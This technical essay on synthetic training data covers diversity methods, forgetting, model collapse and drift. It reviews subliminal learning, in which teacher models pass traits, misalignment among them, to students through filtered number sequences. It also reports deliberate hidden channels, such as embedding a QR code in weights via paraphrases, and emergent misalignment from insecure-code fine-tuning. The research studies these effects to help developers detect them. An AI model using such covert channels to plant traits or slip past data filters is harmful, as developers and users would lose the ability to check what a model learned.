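Personas, short descriptions of the supposed writer or user, are a popular kind of attribute. They can introduce different interests and needs. But when survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues gave models demographic personas, with details such as country, age, sex and education, three of the four untrained models still answered much more uniformly than real people in the same group. Varying the persona may produce differences between groups, but it doesn't restore the differences within them. For the bill summarizer, requests from a nurse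 and an accountant may produce the same bill with different introductions.

Seeds add details that nobody had to list. Their effect depends on whether the teacher uses the substance of the seed or only paraphrases it. *Intent Factored Generation* separates substance from wording for any prompt. The model first samples keywords or a summary at a high temperature, which varies the idea, and then writes the text based on them. Randomness during writing often changes only the phrasing.

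Sometimes a developer wants new phrasing rather than new kinds of problems. Greco and colleagues took 50 combinations of introductions and answer formats and varied their tone, length, order and other features, leaving the underlying problems unchanged. After a model was trained on the results, its scores varied about half as much when testers reworded the prompts.

### A supervising model that checks for repetition

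In *MetaSynth* (Riaz, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2025), a supervising model, Claude 3 Sonnet, adjusts its prompts based on the documents already generated. It extracts keywords from seed documents and prompts an agent with a suitable role, such as a fintech entrepreneur, to write a document. Another agent summarizes it, and a third compares the summary with those of earlier documents. If the new document is too similar, the supervisor adds related keywords and prompts an agent with a different role, such as a venture capitalist, to rewrite it.

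The control was a fixed prompt containing five real documents as examples, earlier outputs, and an instruction to write something different. The table compares financial documents from MetaSynth and the fixed prompt with ordinary financial web pages. The last column shows how much of the gap between the fixed prompt and the web pages MetaSynth closed.

| Measure of diversity | Fixed prompt | MetaSynth | Web pages | Gap closed |
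|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of four-word sequences | 0.922 | 1.347 | 1.608 | 62% |
| Task2Vec (structure and meaning) | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.212 | 39% |
| Distance to the most similar document | 0.090 | 0.138 | 0.236 | 33% |
| Average distance between documents | 0.196 | 0.205 | 0.304 | 8% |

Riaz and colleagues write that their data approaches the diversity of the text used for pretraining. This is fair for wording, but the documents hardly cover a wider range of meaning. The method seems good at removing stock phrases and near copies but much worse at reaching new subjects. The biomedical documents show the same pattern, closing 58% of the gap for four-word sequences but only 12% for average distance.

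MetaSynth's documents were still more useful for training than those from the fixed prompt. Riaz and colleagues continued Mistral-7B's general training on equal amounts of web pages and synthetic documents. Its average score on five financial tests was 63.2 with the fixed prompt's documents and 65.2 with MetaSynth's, compared with 63.4 for the original model. In biomedicine, it scored 50.5 with the fixed prompt's documents and 55.0 with MetaSynth's, compared with 52.9 for the original model. However, MetaSynth took about 3.6 minutes per document on a single thread, while the fixed prompt needs a few seconds. A developer could instead use that time to generate many more simple drafts and discard the similar ones. They did not compare the two approaches given the same generation time.

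### Several teachers

Teacher models that favour different answers could fill each other's gaps. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested this with 18 open models by collecting 50 answers to each of a large set of open-ended questions. Their score is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest possible total. No model scored best on every question.

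Combining answers from two models helped little. Compared with 50 answers from the best model alone, 25 answers from each of the two best models raised the score by 1.8 points on questions from real users but lowered it by 1.4 points on a smaller curated set. Choosing the best model for each question would have raised the score on the real users' questions from 23.8% to 33.0%, but this requires knowing the best model in advance. A small program trained to predict the best model reached 26.3%.

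A second teacher therefore adds variety mainly where its favourites differ from the first one's, and often they don't. In the metaphor experiments by Fortier and colleagues, base models from three different families all preferred a shadow for doubt and a bridge for language, though they disagreed about time. Liu and colleagues also measured the answers without training students on them, and the comparison in the Olmo 3 study was uncertain, so using several teachers remains a plausible but largely untested way to improve training data.

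### How a goal can widen and narrow the data

Conditioning on a goal adds cases that the data lacked, but it can also fill the set with one version of them. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 bills, spread evenly over ten kinds, and none that amends an earlier sum. Its effective number of kinds, the inverse of the chance that two randomly drawn bills are the same kind, is 10. Adding 500 bills with amended sums raises it to 11. Adding 1,000 instead gives 10.3, and adding 10,000 gives 2.2, because two thirds of the set is then a single kind.

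Even the right number of samples can cover too little of the subgoal. A law can change an earlier sum by replacing the figure, raising it by a percentage, extending it for another year or cancelling part of it. A teacher told to "include a sum that replaces an earlier figure" will mostly write replacements, and a verifier that searches for "strike" and "insert" will reject the other kinds of change. The dataset then passes a check for amended amounts, but the student learns only one way to amend an amount.

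FAC Synthesis provides evidence that targeting can widen a dataset. Its new samples for toxicity detection activated most of the features that the existing data had not activated.

MetaSynth's only goal was "finance", and its agents looked for repetition, yet Riaz and colleagues noticed a strong bias towards cryptocurrency, decentralized finance, and environmental and social investing. They suspect the teacher's post-training caused it. *AutoSFT* describes a narrower case, in which the existing samples for the repetition skill all used one template. More varied wording helped there, probably because the skill concerns the form of an answer.

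None of these experiments measures the tradeoff directly. That would require having the same teacher write equally large sets with and without the diagnosis, then comparing how many versions of the target case each set contains. CRAFT has the right control, but its reported test scores don't show whether a set of questions is narrow or badly matched to the test.

Until someone runs this comparison, a sensible precaution is to treat each reading of the goal as a separate attribute. The developer can ask the teacher to list the ways a bill may change an earlier sum, add any missing ones found in real bills, and set a number of samples for each. Rios-Sialer argues that diversity is meaningful only relative to the differences that matter to the people concerned. For this summarizer, those are the different ways a law can change an amount, so a count of accepted samples for each is more informative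 than a general diversity score.

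## Unintended changes that synthetic data carries into the model

Drift is any change in the data or the trained model that is not part of the stated goal. Suppose a developer trains a bill summarizer to keep monetary amounts in its summaries. The trained model keeps them, but it is also worse at programming, uses its teacher model's stock phrases and refuses fewer harmful requests. A test that checks only the amounts would miss these other changes.

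Unintended changes can start before training, when the criteria and prompts written for a goal don't quite match it. Training on one skill can also weaken others, and the student model can copy the teacher model's mistakes and style along with the skill. The student can also pick up a trait of the teacher from data in which no reader would notice it.

### How a goal changes on its way into the data

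In CRAFT, which builds training data from failed rubric criteria, a goal can change before it becomes a training example. Suppose a criterion requires a legal answer to cite the controlling statute, presumably so a reader can check that the law supports the answer. A language model describes the capability this requires, leaving out the details of the case. Another model call names each cluster of descriptions after reading only some of them, and further calls write broader labels for the higher levels of the cluster tree. By then, the requirement might have become "supports legal claims with authority".

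The examples in the teacher's prompt preserve some of the original detail, but the filters that Gupta and colleagues describe screen for repetition and don't check whether the teacher's answers cite the controlling statute. A student could therefore learn a proxy for the goal, which is to cite some statute rather than the controlling one.

The judge can introduce the same proxy earlier. If the judge accepts any plausible citation, a student that cites the wrong law passes the criterion, and the system generates no data for that weakness. CRAFT uses a second model to check whether groups move between labels in repeated trials, but a stable label can still be too broad. This loss of detail is one possible reason for CRAFT's losses on two finance benchmarks. A developer could check for lost detail by showing an expert a few dozen finished samples without their labels, asking what the samples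 teach, and comparing the answers with the original criteria.

### Gains on the target and losses elsewhere

Training on correct, relevant samples can still damage a model's other skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured this damage by training on answers written by Llama 3.3 70B, after a program had removed all the wrong ones. The tasks were IFEval, which tests instruction following; MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle.

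Each student was trained on one task, then tested on the other two, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety datasets. The table compares supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers with GRPO, which trains on the student's own answers. "Loss" is the average drop in score on these tests, in percentage points, so a negative loss is an improvement.

| Student | Target task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
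|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to which model writes the answers and when. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the student towards answers it might never have given, while GRPO mostly shifts probability among answers it already gives. Fine-tuning on answers that the student wrote once, before training, still caused severe forgetting. When the student wrote new answers before each pass over the data, it improved as much as it did with the teacher's answers, with little or no forgetting.

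But the training settings may explain much of the loss. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) repeated the experiment with the largest loss in the table, Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO's score on MMLU and caused essentially no loss on the other tests. In another experiment, on choosing software tools, gentler settings lowered the score on the target task by 1.03 points but reduced the loss on the other tests by 9.27 points.

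Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate when training the student on its own answers, and found that it reduced both forgetting and the gain. The different result may be due to the smaller batches, which give the model more update steps in each pass over the data.

Better settings don't remove the tradeoff for every task. On US bar exam questions, the best compromise Joshi and colleagues found for supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere. They compared it with self-distillation, in which the model being trained writes an answer and a copy that has seen the correct answer guides it token by token. Self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 elsewhere. When they allowed a loss of at most three points, supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3 points and self-distillation gained 18.5.

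### Human answers compared with generated ones

Synthetic data doesn't necessarily cause more forgetting than human data. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) compared human answers with correct answers the student wrote itself and with human answers the student rephrased. Each cell in the table gives the relative change in the target score, then the average relative change on other tasks, both in percent.

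| Student | Target | Human answers | Student's own | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Programming | −21.8 / −38.2 | +5.7 / −8.1 | −4.7 / −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Mathematics | −22.8 / −36.7 | +9.1 / −1.7 | −28.8 / −14.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Programming | −2.2 / −34.7 | +1.6 / +3.1 | −9.6 / −5.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Mathematics | −17.8 / −14.1 | +9.6 / +0.3 | +4.8 / −1.1 |

Training on the human answers made the students worse even at the target task, which suggests that the training settings were poorly suited to those answers. With a learning rate 200 times lower, Llama's programming score rose by 1.3% and its other scores fell by only 1.6%, but it probably learned very little. In a separate run, a penalty kept the reported change in the weights at zero, and the programming score still rose by 2.2%, so differences of this size may be noise.

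Wu and colleagues explain the results by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probabilities to the tokens of a text. For Llama, the human programming answers had an average perplexity of 4.83, compared with 1.16 for its own. Leaving the most surprising quarter or so of the tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated the forgetting caused by training on human answers. Llama's programming score also rose by 3.2%. How predictable the text is to the model therefore seems to matter more than whether a person or a model wrote it.

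Masking surprising tokens could conflict with filling a capability gap, because those tokens may be the ones the student needs to learn. If a summarizer predicts the old sum in an amended bill, the new sum is a surprising token, and masking it would prevent the model from learning the correction from that example. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes another remedy, mixing text generated by the model itself with the new training data. This greatly reduced forgetting, but most of the experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters.

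### The teacher's errors and style

Supervised fine-tuning reaches its lowest loss when the student gives each answer the same probability as the training data does, including wrong answers. The finished model can correct its teacher's occasional errors but make its systematic ones worse. Suppose the teacher reports the old sum in 20% of its summaries of amended bills, at random. A student that learns these proportions and always picks its most likely answer will report the new sum every time. If the teacher reports the old sum in 60% of the summaries, the same student will report the old sum every time.

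The parser that Lago and colleagues trained on Gemma's sentence trees did far worse than one trained on human annotations. This shows that the parser couldn't correct for Gemma's mistakes, though not that it made the same ones.

Errors in reasoning are harder to trace. Wu and colleagues removed rephrased solutions with wrong final answers but didn't check the steps, and they warn that rephrasing can introduce hallucinations. Training on the remaining solutions lowered Gemma's mathematics score by 28.8%, but training on the original human solutions also lowered it by 22.8%, so bad steps probably explain only a small part of the fall.

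The metaphor experiments by Fortier and colleagues measured how a teacher's style carries over to a student. Claude wrote the added metaphors, which strengthened images the student already favoured but seldom introduced new ones. A teacher's habits may therefore pass on most easily when the student already has similar tendencies. They would then change how often a phrase appears, which a developer can find only by counting phrases before and after training.

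### Traits in data that doesn't mention them

A student model can also acquire a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, through fine-tuning or a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). They then had the teacher continue sequences of random numbers, and removed every answer that contained anything other than numbers in the requested format. They trained a student from the same base model on the remaining answers, without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. Code and written reasoning could also transmit traits, and the traits included misalignment as well as harmless preferences.

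van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment with 10,000 sequences per trait. A control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. They confirmed the effect for animals in Qwen2.5-7B and found a stronger one for politicians. When the teacher favoured Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

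A simple classifier could barely distinguish the number sequences of a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53, where 0.50 is guessing. The effect was uneven. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that loved them, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait. Single-digit numbers transmitted more than three-digit ones, although van der Weijden and colleagues had expected them to transmit less because they leave less room for a hidden signal.

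### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument, which covers a teacher whose weights have moved slightly from a starting point it shares with the student. Let d be the change in the teacher's weights. The matrix J describes how the model's outputs on the training task respond to small changes in its weights, so the teacher's outputs change by about Jd. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

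s = η · JᵀJd

and the overlap between the two changes is

d · s = η · ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher, whatever the training task. If the teacher got its trait from a small gradient step on some loss, then to a first approximation the student's step won't raise that loss.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. Its output on the number task is 2a + b, and its preference for owls increases with a alone. The teacher raises a to 0.1, so its output rises by 0.2. With η = 0.1, training the student to match that output moves its a to 0.04 and its b to 0.02, which also slightly increases its preference for owls. In a different model, the output might be −2a + b. Training it to match the same rise of 0.2 would move a to −0.04 and reduce the student's preference for owls.

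The argument covers only one small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not stay aligned, especially if the teacher has moved far from the starting point it shared with the student. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training with small networks that recognize handwritten digits. They trained the student only on random noise, to match three extra teacher outputs that didn't represent any digit. The student still recognized 55.3% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

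The student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition in 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from each update, the student matched the three outputs just as well, but its accuracy fell to 10.1%. The weak but persistent alignment was therefore enough to transfer the skill.

The theorem doesn't directly cover a teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt, because the prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that such a prompt acts much like adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Removing the vector while the teacher generated its numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. Across 16 animals, the traits that passed to the student tended to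 be those the vector could produce in an untrained model (correlation 0.75). Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which may be why transfer between models is weak.

### How general the effect is

Many early experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is a product BA, whose rank r limits how many independent directions it can use. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trainable.

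*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the peak at middle ranks came from using one learning rate for every rank. With a separately tuned rate and 25,800 number sequences, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA, but LoRA makes it much easier to produce. These figures come from the learning rates that gave the strongest transfer, so a typical training run might show less.

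Low-rank adapters and penalties on weight changes are common ways to limit forgetting, but these results suggest that using them could also strengthen the transfer of hidden traits. Generating more data could have the same effect. At higher ranks, two passes over a larger dataset had more effect than 40 passes over a small one.

How much it helps to use a teacher with a different base model from the student's depends on the kind of data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that subliminal learning does not occur between different base models, but Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between them. A related effect, phantom transfer, occurs more readily between different models. In the phantom transfer experiments, a teacher with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered ordinary instructions, and a judge removed any answer that seemed to hint at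 the preference. Later work found that subtle traces of it remained in the text and that readers could often identify them.

Hidden signals in numbers are easier to destroy. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data removed the effect. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that seven traits mostly faded or held steady over several generations of models. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

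In these studies, researchers deliberately gave the teacher a strong preference. In ordinary goal-conditioned generation, the teacher's prompt may contain a persona or a description of a weakness, which the student also never sees. Some of that prompt's influence might reach the student by the same mechanism, but none of these experiments tested this. Alemohammad and colleagues found that a small student learned most from its own text and that of a closely related model. Those teachers are also the most likely to pass on hidden traits, so choosing a teacher involves a tradeoff. Someone could also exploit such a channel deliberately, as Thrush and colleagues did when they used ordinary-looking paraphrases to put a QR code in a student's weights.

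### Narrow data and changes in behaviour

Data with a visible flaw can also have effects far beyond its subject. In a study by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), a model fine-tuned to write insecure code became broadly misaligned (emergent misalignment). Feng and colleagues cite other work in which a penalty for moving away from the original model kept the misalignment narrow, but in their own experiments the same kind of penalty strengthened hidden preferences, so it doesn't prevent unintended changes in every case.

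Broad change is a particular concern when the developer's goal is a behaviour instead of a skill. The subliminal experiments are unusual in that they used generated data to instil a stated preference and then checked what else had changed. In the animal experiments by van der Weijden and colleagues, the share of Qwen's answers that named an animal as requested fell from about 99% to 50%. In the politician experiments, the control refused to name a favourite in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. The trained students refused less often, so training for one preference had also weakened a reluctance to discuss politicians.

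The preferences spread across many topics. Feng and colleagues found that students mentioned the favoured animal in answers to everyday requests, such as one for a short story. Many of these students answered "Qwen" when asked directly for their favourite animal, so testing with direct questions alone would have missed much of the change.

The preferences often failed to spread across system prompts. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it named them in 97.9% of answers under the ChatGPT prompt but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. A developer who tests a new behaviour under only one system prompt could therefore badly misjudge how far it extends.

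### Checks for drift

The basic check for unintended changes is to run the same tests on the model before and after training, including tests unrelated to the goal. Measurements from the training run may not reveal a problem. Joshi and colleagues could not tell the runs with severe forgetting from the others by the loss on the new task or by how far the weights moved.

A small set of tests can be enough to choose the training settings. Joshi and colleagues used nine categories of test, but three of them (general knowledge, mathematics and harmful requests) led to the same choices as all nine on two further tasks. They had picked these three because they worked on an earlier task. About half of the other sets that worked on the earlier task did equally well on the two further tasks, so a developer should run the full set once before relying on a shorter one.

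The tests should include tasks where the model has to write an answer, because Joshi and colleagues found most of the loss there, while multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable. *CapTrack* (2026) measured forgetting in models trained for law and medicine and found that robustness and default behaviour suffered most. For the summarizer, it would be useful to add badly formatted bills, multi-turn conversations and requests it should refuse.

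A control student can help find the cause of a change. For hidden traits, the control trains on the same number of samples generated by the same teacher without the special prompt, as in the experiments by van der Weijden and colleagues. If both students lose the same skill, the prompt probably didn't cause the loss. Repeating the process with a teacher from another model family can show which changes come from the first teacher. It won't reveal mistakes that both teachers make, and the phantom transfer results show that some traits pass between families.

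Tests for a specific trait can miss a related one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may shift towards a trait similar to the teacher's. For example, a teacher that loves emerald could produce a student that prefers another shade of green. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a student misbehaves in one answer out of 1,000, a test with 500 independent prompts has a 61% chance of missing the misbehaviour.

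A clean test result also applies only to the training settings used in the test. The same 25,800 number sequences barely affected a fully fine-tuned student but gave a student with a rank-1 adapter a strong preference for cats. A developer who changes the adapter, the penalties or the amount of data should repeat the tests, even if the samples come from the same teacher and prompt.

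## Model collapse under repeated training on generated data

A student model trained once on samples from a fixed teacher may pick up the teacher's errors. In a loop, each newly trained model generates the training data for the next, so each can inherit its predecessor's errors and add its own. Researchers disagree about how much degradation, and what kind, should be called model collapse.

### When fine-tuning becomes a loop

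A loop forms when a developer makes the trained student the next teacher, or adds the student's output to the training data for a later model that will also write samples. For the bill summarizer, this could happen if the developer stopped paying for a large teacher and let the student write next year's training summaries. Generating data in many rounds doesn't create a loop by itself. Kessler and colleagues used up to ten rounds, but the teacher that wrote the samples never trained on them.

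*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* treats repeated fine-tuning of a pretrained model as the same kind of loop as repeated training from scratch. Starting each round from the original weights doesn't break the loop, because the generated text also carries errors from one round to the next. Reinforcement learning with GRPO also trains a model repeatedly on its own answers, but a scorer determines which answers become more likely, so every step adds outside information. A verifier can also add outside information when a model is repeatedly trained on generated data.

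### How sampling loses information

The basic mechanism appears even in the simplest model, a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Fit the distribution to n samples, draw n new samples from the fit, and fit again. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is

s² = (1/n) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the mean of the samples. The samples lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one:

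Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² = Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)²

The first term on the right has an expected value of nσ². The second has an expected value of σ², because the mean of n samples has a variance of σ²/n. The expected estimate is therefore (1 − 1/n)σ², and the same factor applies in every round:

E[σₜ²] = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ · σ²

With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% per round, so about 37% of it remains after 100 rounds and about 0.004% after 1,000.

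Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias, so the expected variance stays constant. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance still goes to zero. For example, if each round multiplies the variance by either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the expected value doesn't change, but one round of each leaves only 75% of the variance. The variance shrinks in most runs, but grows enough in a few to keep the average constant. With the unbiased estimate and n = 100, the variance in a typical run falls to about 36% of the original after 100 rounds. Suresh and colleagues find that the number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to n.

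Rare cases disappear first. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean doesn't change, values more than one original standard deviation from the mean become about three times rarer, while those more than three away become over 3,000 times rarer.

The same happens with separate categories. A kind of bill that makes up 1% of the data has a 37% chance of being absent from the next 100 samples, compared with 0.003% for a kind that makes up 10%. A model that fits the sample exactly gives the missing kind a probability of zero, so no later round can bring it back.

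Suresh and colleagues prove that a case with λ examples in the original data survives k rounds with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−λ/k)

For ten rounds, this formula guarantees at least a 39% chance of survival for a case with five examples and a 99% chance for one with fifty. The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, so if only five bills cancel part of an earlier sum, their guaranteed chance is the same in a dataset of 50,000 bills as in one of 500.

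### Three sources of error and an early experiment

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) identifies three sources of error, all of which affect real language models. Statistical approximation error comes from finite samples and disappears as the samples grow. Functional expressivity error occurs when a model can't represent the data, as when a single normal distribution has to fit two separate clusters. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, such as the choice of objective, and would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

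Shumailov and colleagues, who first released their work in 2023, distinguish early collapse, in which the model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data. Their language-model experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but much of the later debate refers to it. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-2 dataset. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens for each block. They trained the next model on these continuations and repeated the process for at least nine generations.

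Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34. Perplexity rose when later generations trained only on generated text, but the model degraded only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. In one example without repetition controls, the ninth generation continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

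With repeated training, more of the generated text consisted of passages to which the first model assigned high probability, which fits the loss of rare cases. But later models also produced some passages that the first model would almost never have generated. Shumailov and colleagues penalized repetition to check whether repeated phrases caused the problem, and the penalty doubled the perplexity.

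Every generation of the model continued passages from the real articles, which made the loop milder because real text guided the output even when none of it was in the training data. But the models generated these continuations with beam search, which keeps the five most likely partial continuations at each step. This made the loop harsher because beam search favours common text even if the model is perfect, so not all of the narrowing came from repeated training.

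The damage was also less severe than the jackrabbit example suggests. In *Position*, a critical review of research on collapse, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that perplexity in the 2023 version first rose, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

### Replacing data and accumulating it

The experiment without original data discarded the old dataset in every round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each round adds its data to all the earlier data. They call discarding the old data "replace" and keeping it "accumulate".

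They analysed linear regression to explain why the regimes differ. In linear regression, a model predicts a number y from inputs x using a list of coefficients w. The first round fits w to real data. Each later round uses the latest fit to generate new values of y for the same inputs, adds random noise of a fixed size, and fits w again.

Let eₙ be the error that the noise in round n would cause by itself. If each round replaces the data, the new fit starts from the old one and adds the whole error:

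wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ

The errors are independent, so the expected squared errors add up. After n rounds the total is n times the first-round error. If the data accumulate, the new dataset makes up only 1/n of the total, so it moves the fit by only 1/n as much:

wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

Squaring turns 1/n into 1/n², and the expected error is the first-round error multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² < π²/6 ≈ 1.645

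The accumulated dataset also grows, which might explain the benefit. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third regime that discards all earlier data but generates n times as much data in round n as in the first round. Its error grows with the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which rises slowly but without limit. The table gives the expected error as a multiple of the first-round error.

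| Rounds | Replace | Replace with growing datasets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

After ten rounds, replacing the data gives more than six times as much error as accumulating it, although only a tenth of the accumulated data is real. Larger synthetic datasets account for much of the difference, and keeping the earlier data, including the original, accounts for the rest.

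Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, extended the result to regression with new inputs in every round. Ott also proved that accumulating data across rounds keeps the variance of a repeatedly fitted normal distribution above zero. If new data replaces the old in each round, the variance goes to zero unless the number of samples grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds.

### Tests with language models

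Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained a series of small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, starting each model from scratch. Each model generated as many new stories as the original set contained for the next round of training. The table shows the loss on test stories, where lower is better. In the "larger replacement" setting, the training set is the same size as the accumulated data but contains only text from the latest model.

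| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulate | Round 4, replace | Round 4, larger replacement | Round 10, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | not tested | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 2, 126M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested | not tested |

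Replacing the data raised the loss for every model, while accumulating it lowered the loss slightly. The low sampling temperature made replacement far worse, because it removed unlikely text in every round. It made almost no difference with accumulation, presumably because the original stories were still in the training data.

The lower loss under accumulation may come from longer training rather than anything new in the synthetic stories, since each later model made one pass over a larger dataset. In another test with a fifth of the stories, accumulating data for four rounds lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28. Training three times on the same original stories, with no synthetic data from the loop, lowered it to 1.99. Accumulation prevented damage here, but extra passes over the original data would have been a better use of the computation.

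The accumulation runs covered only a few rounds, so the claim that the loss stays bounded over many more depends on the theory. The "real" data in the experiment, the TinyStories collection, was itself written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This doesn't affect the comparison between the regimes, but simple stories contain fewer rare cases than legislation does.

In an experiment with images of faces, the error rose slowly over the rounds even with accumulation. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories largely disappeared. The model could still reproduce glasses when it reconstructed a real photograph, so it had kept the ability to represent them even though it rarely generated them. A teacher model with the same problem could summarize a bill that amends an earlier sum but would almost never write one.

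### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the accumulation study, read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three concern population risk, which is a model's average error on real data. The others concern changes in the output or in the value of additional data. Schaeffer and colleagues applied all eight to the regression above:

| Definition of collapse | Accumulate | Replace |
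|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic rise in average error | No | Yes |
| Any rise in average error compared with real data alone | Yes | Yes |
| Average error grows without limit | No | Yes |
| Variance shrinks towards zero | No | No |
| Error falls with more data in a different way than before | Yes | Yes |
| Main groups in the real data disappear or merge | No | No |
| Rare cases disappear | No | No |
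| Output appears that the real data would never contain | No | No |

When data accumulates, the error rises by up to 64.5% and then levels off. This is collapse if any increase counts, but not if the error has to grow without limit. Because of this disagreement, researchers have interpreted the same results differently. In 2023, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues found that the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, and they called this collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

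The last column also shows that the regression can tell us little about rare cases. The experimenter fixes the inputs and the size of the noise, so the variance can't shrink and no group of inputs can disappear, even when each round replaces the data. The limit of π²/6 therefore applies to average error and doesn't guarantee that accumulating data will preserve bills with cancelled sums.

Papers can also switch between definitions without noting it. Shumailov and colleagues define collapse by the loss of rare cases and of resemblance to the original data, but their theorem about the normal distribution also proves that the expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this growth to the mean drifting further from its starting point, not to the shrinking variance. Their claim that the variance's contribution goes to zero is incorrect, but that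 contribution does stay bounded, so their explanation holds.

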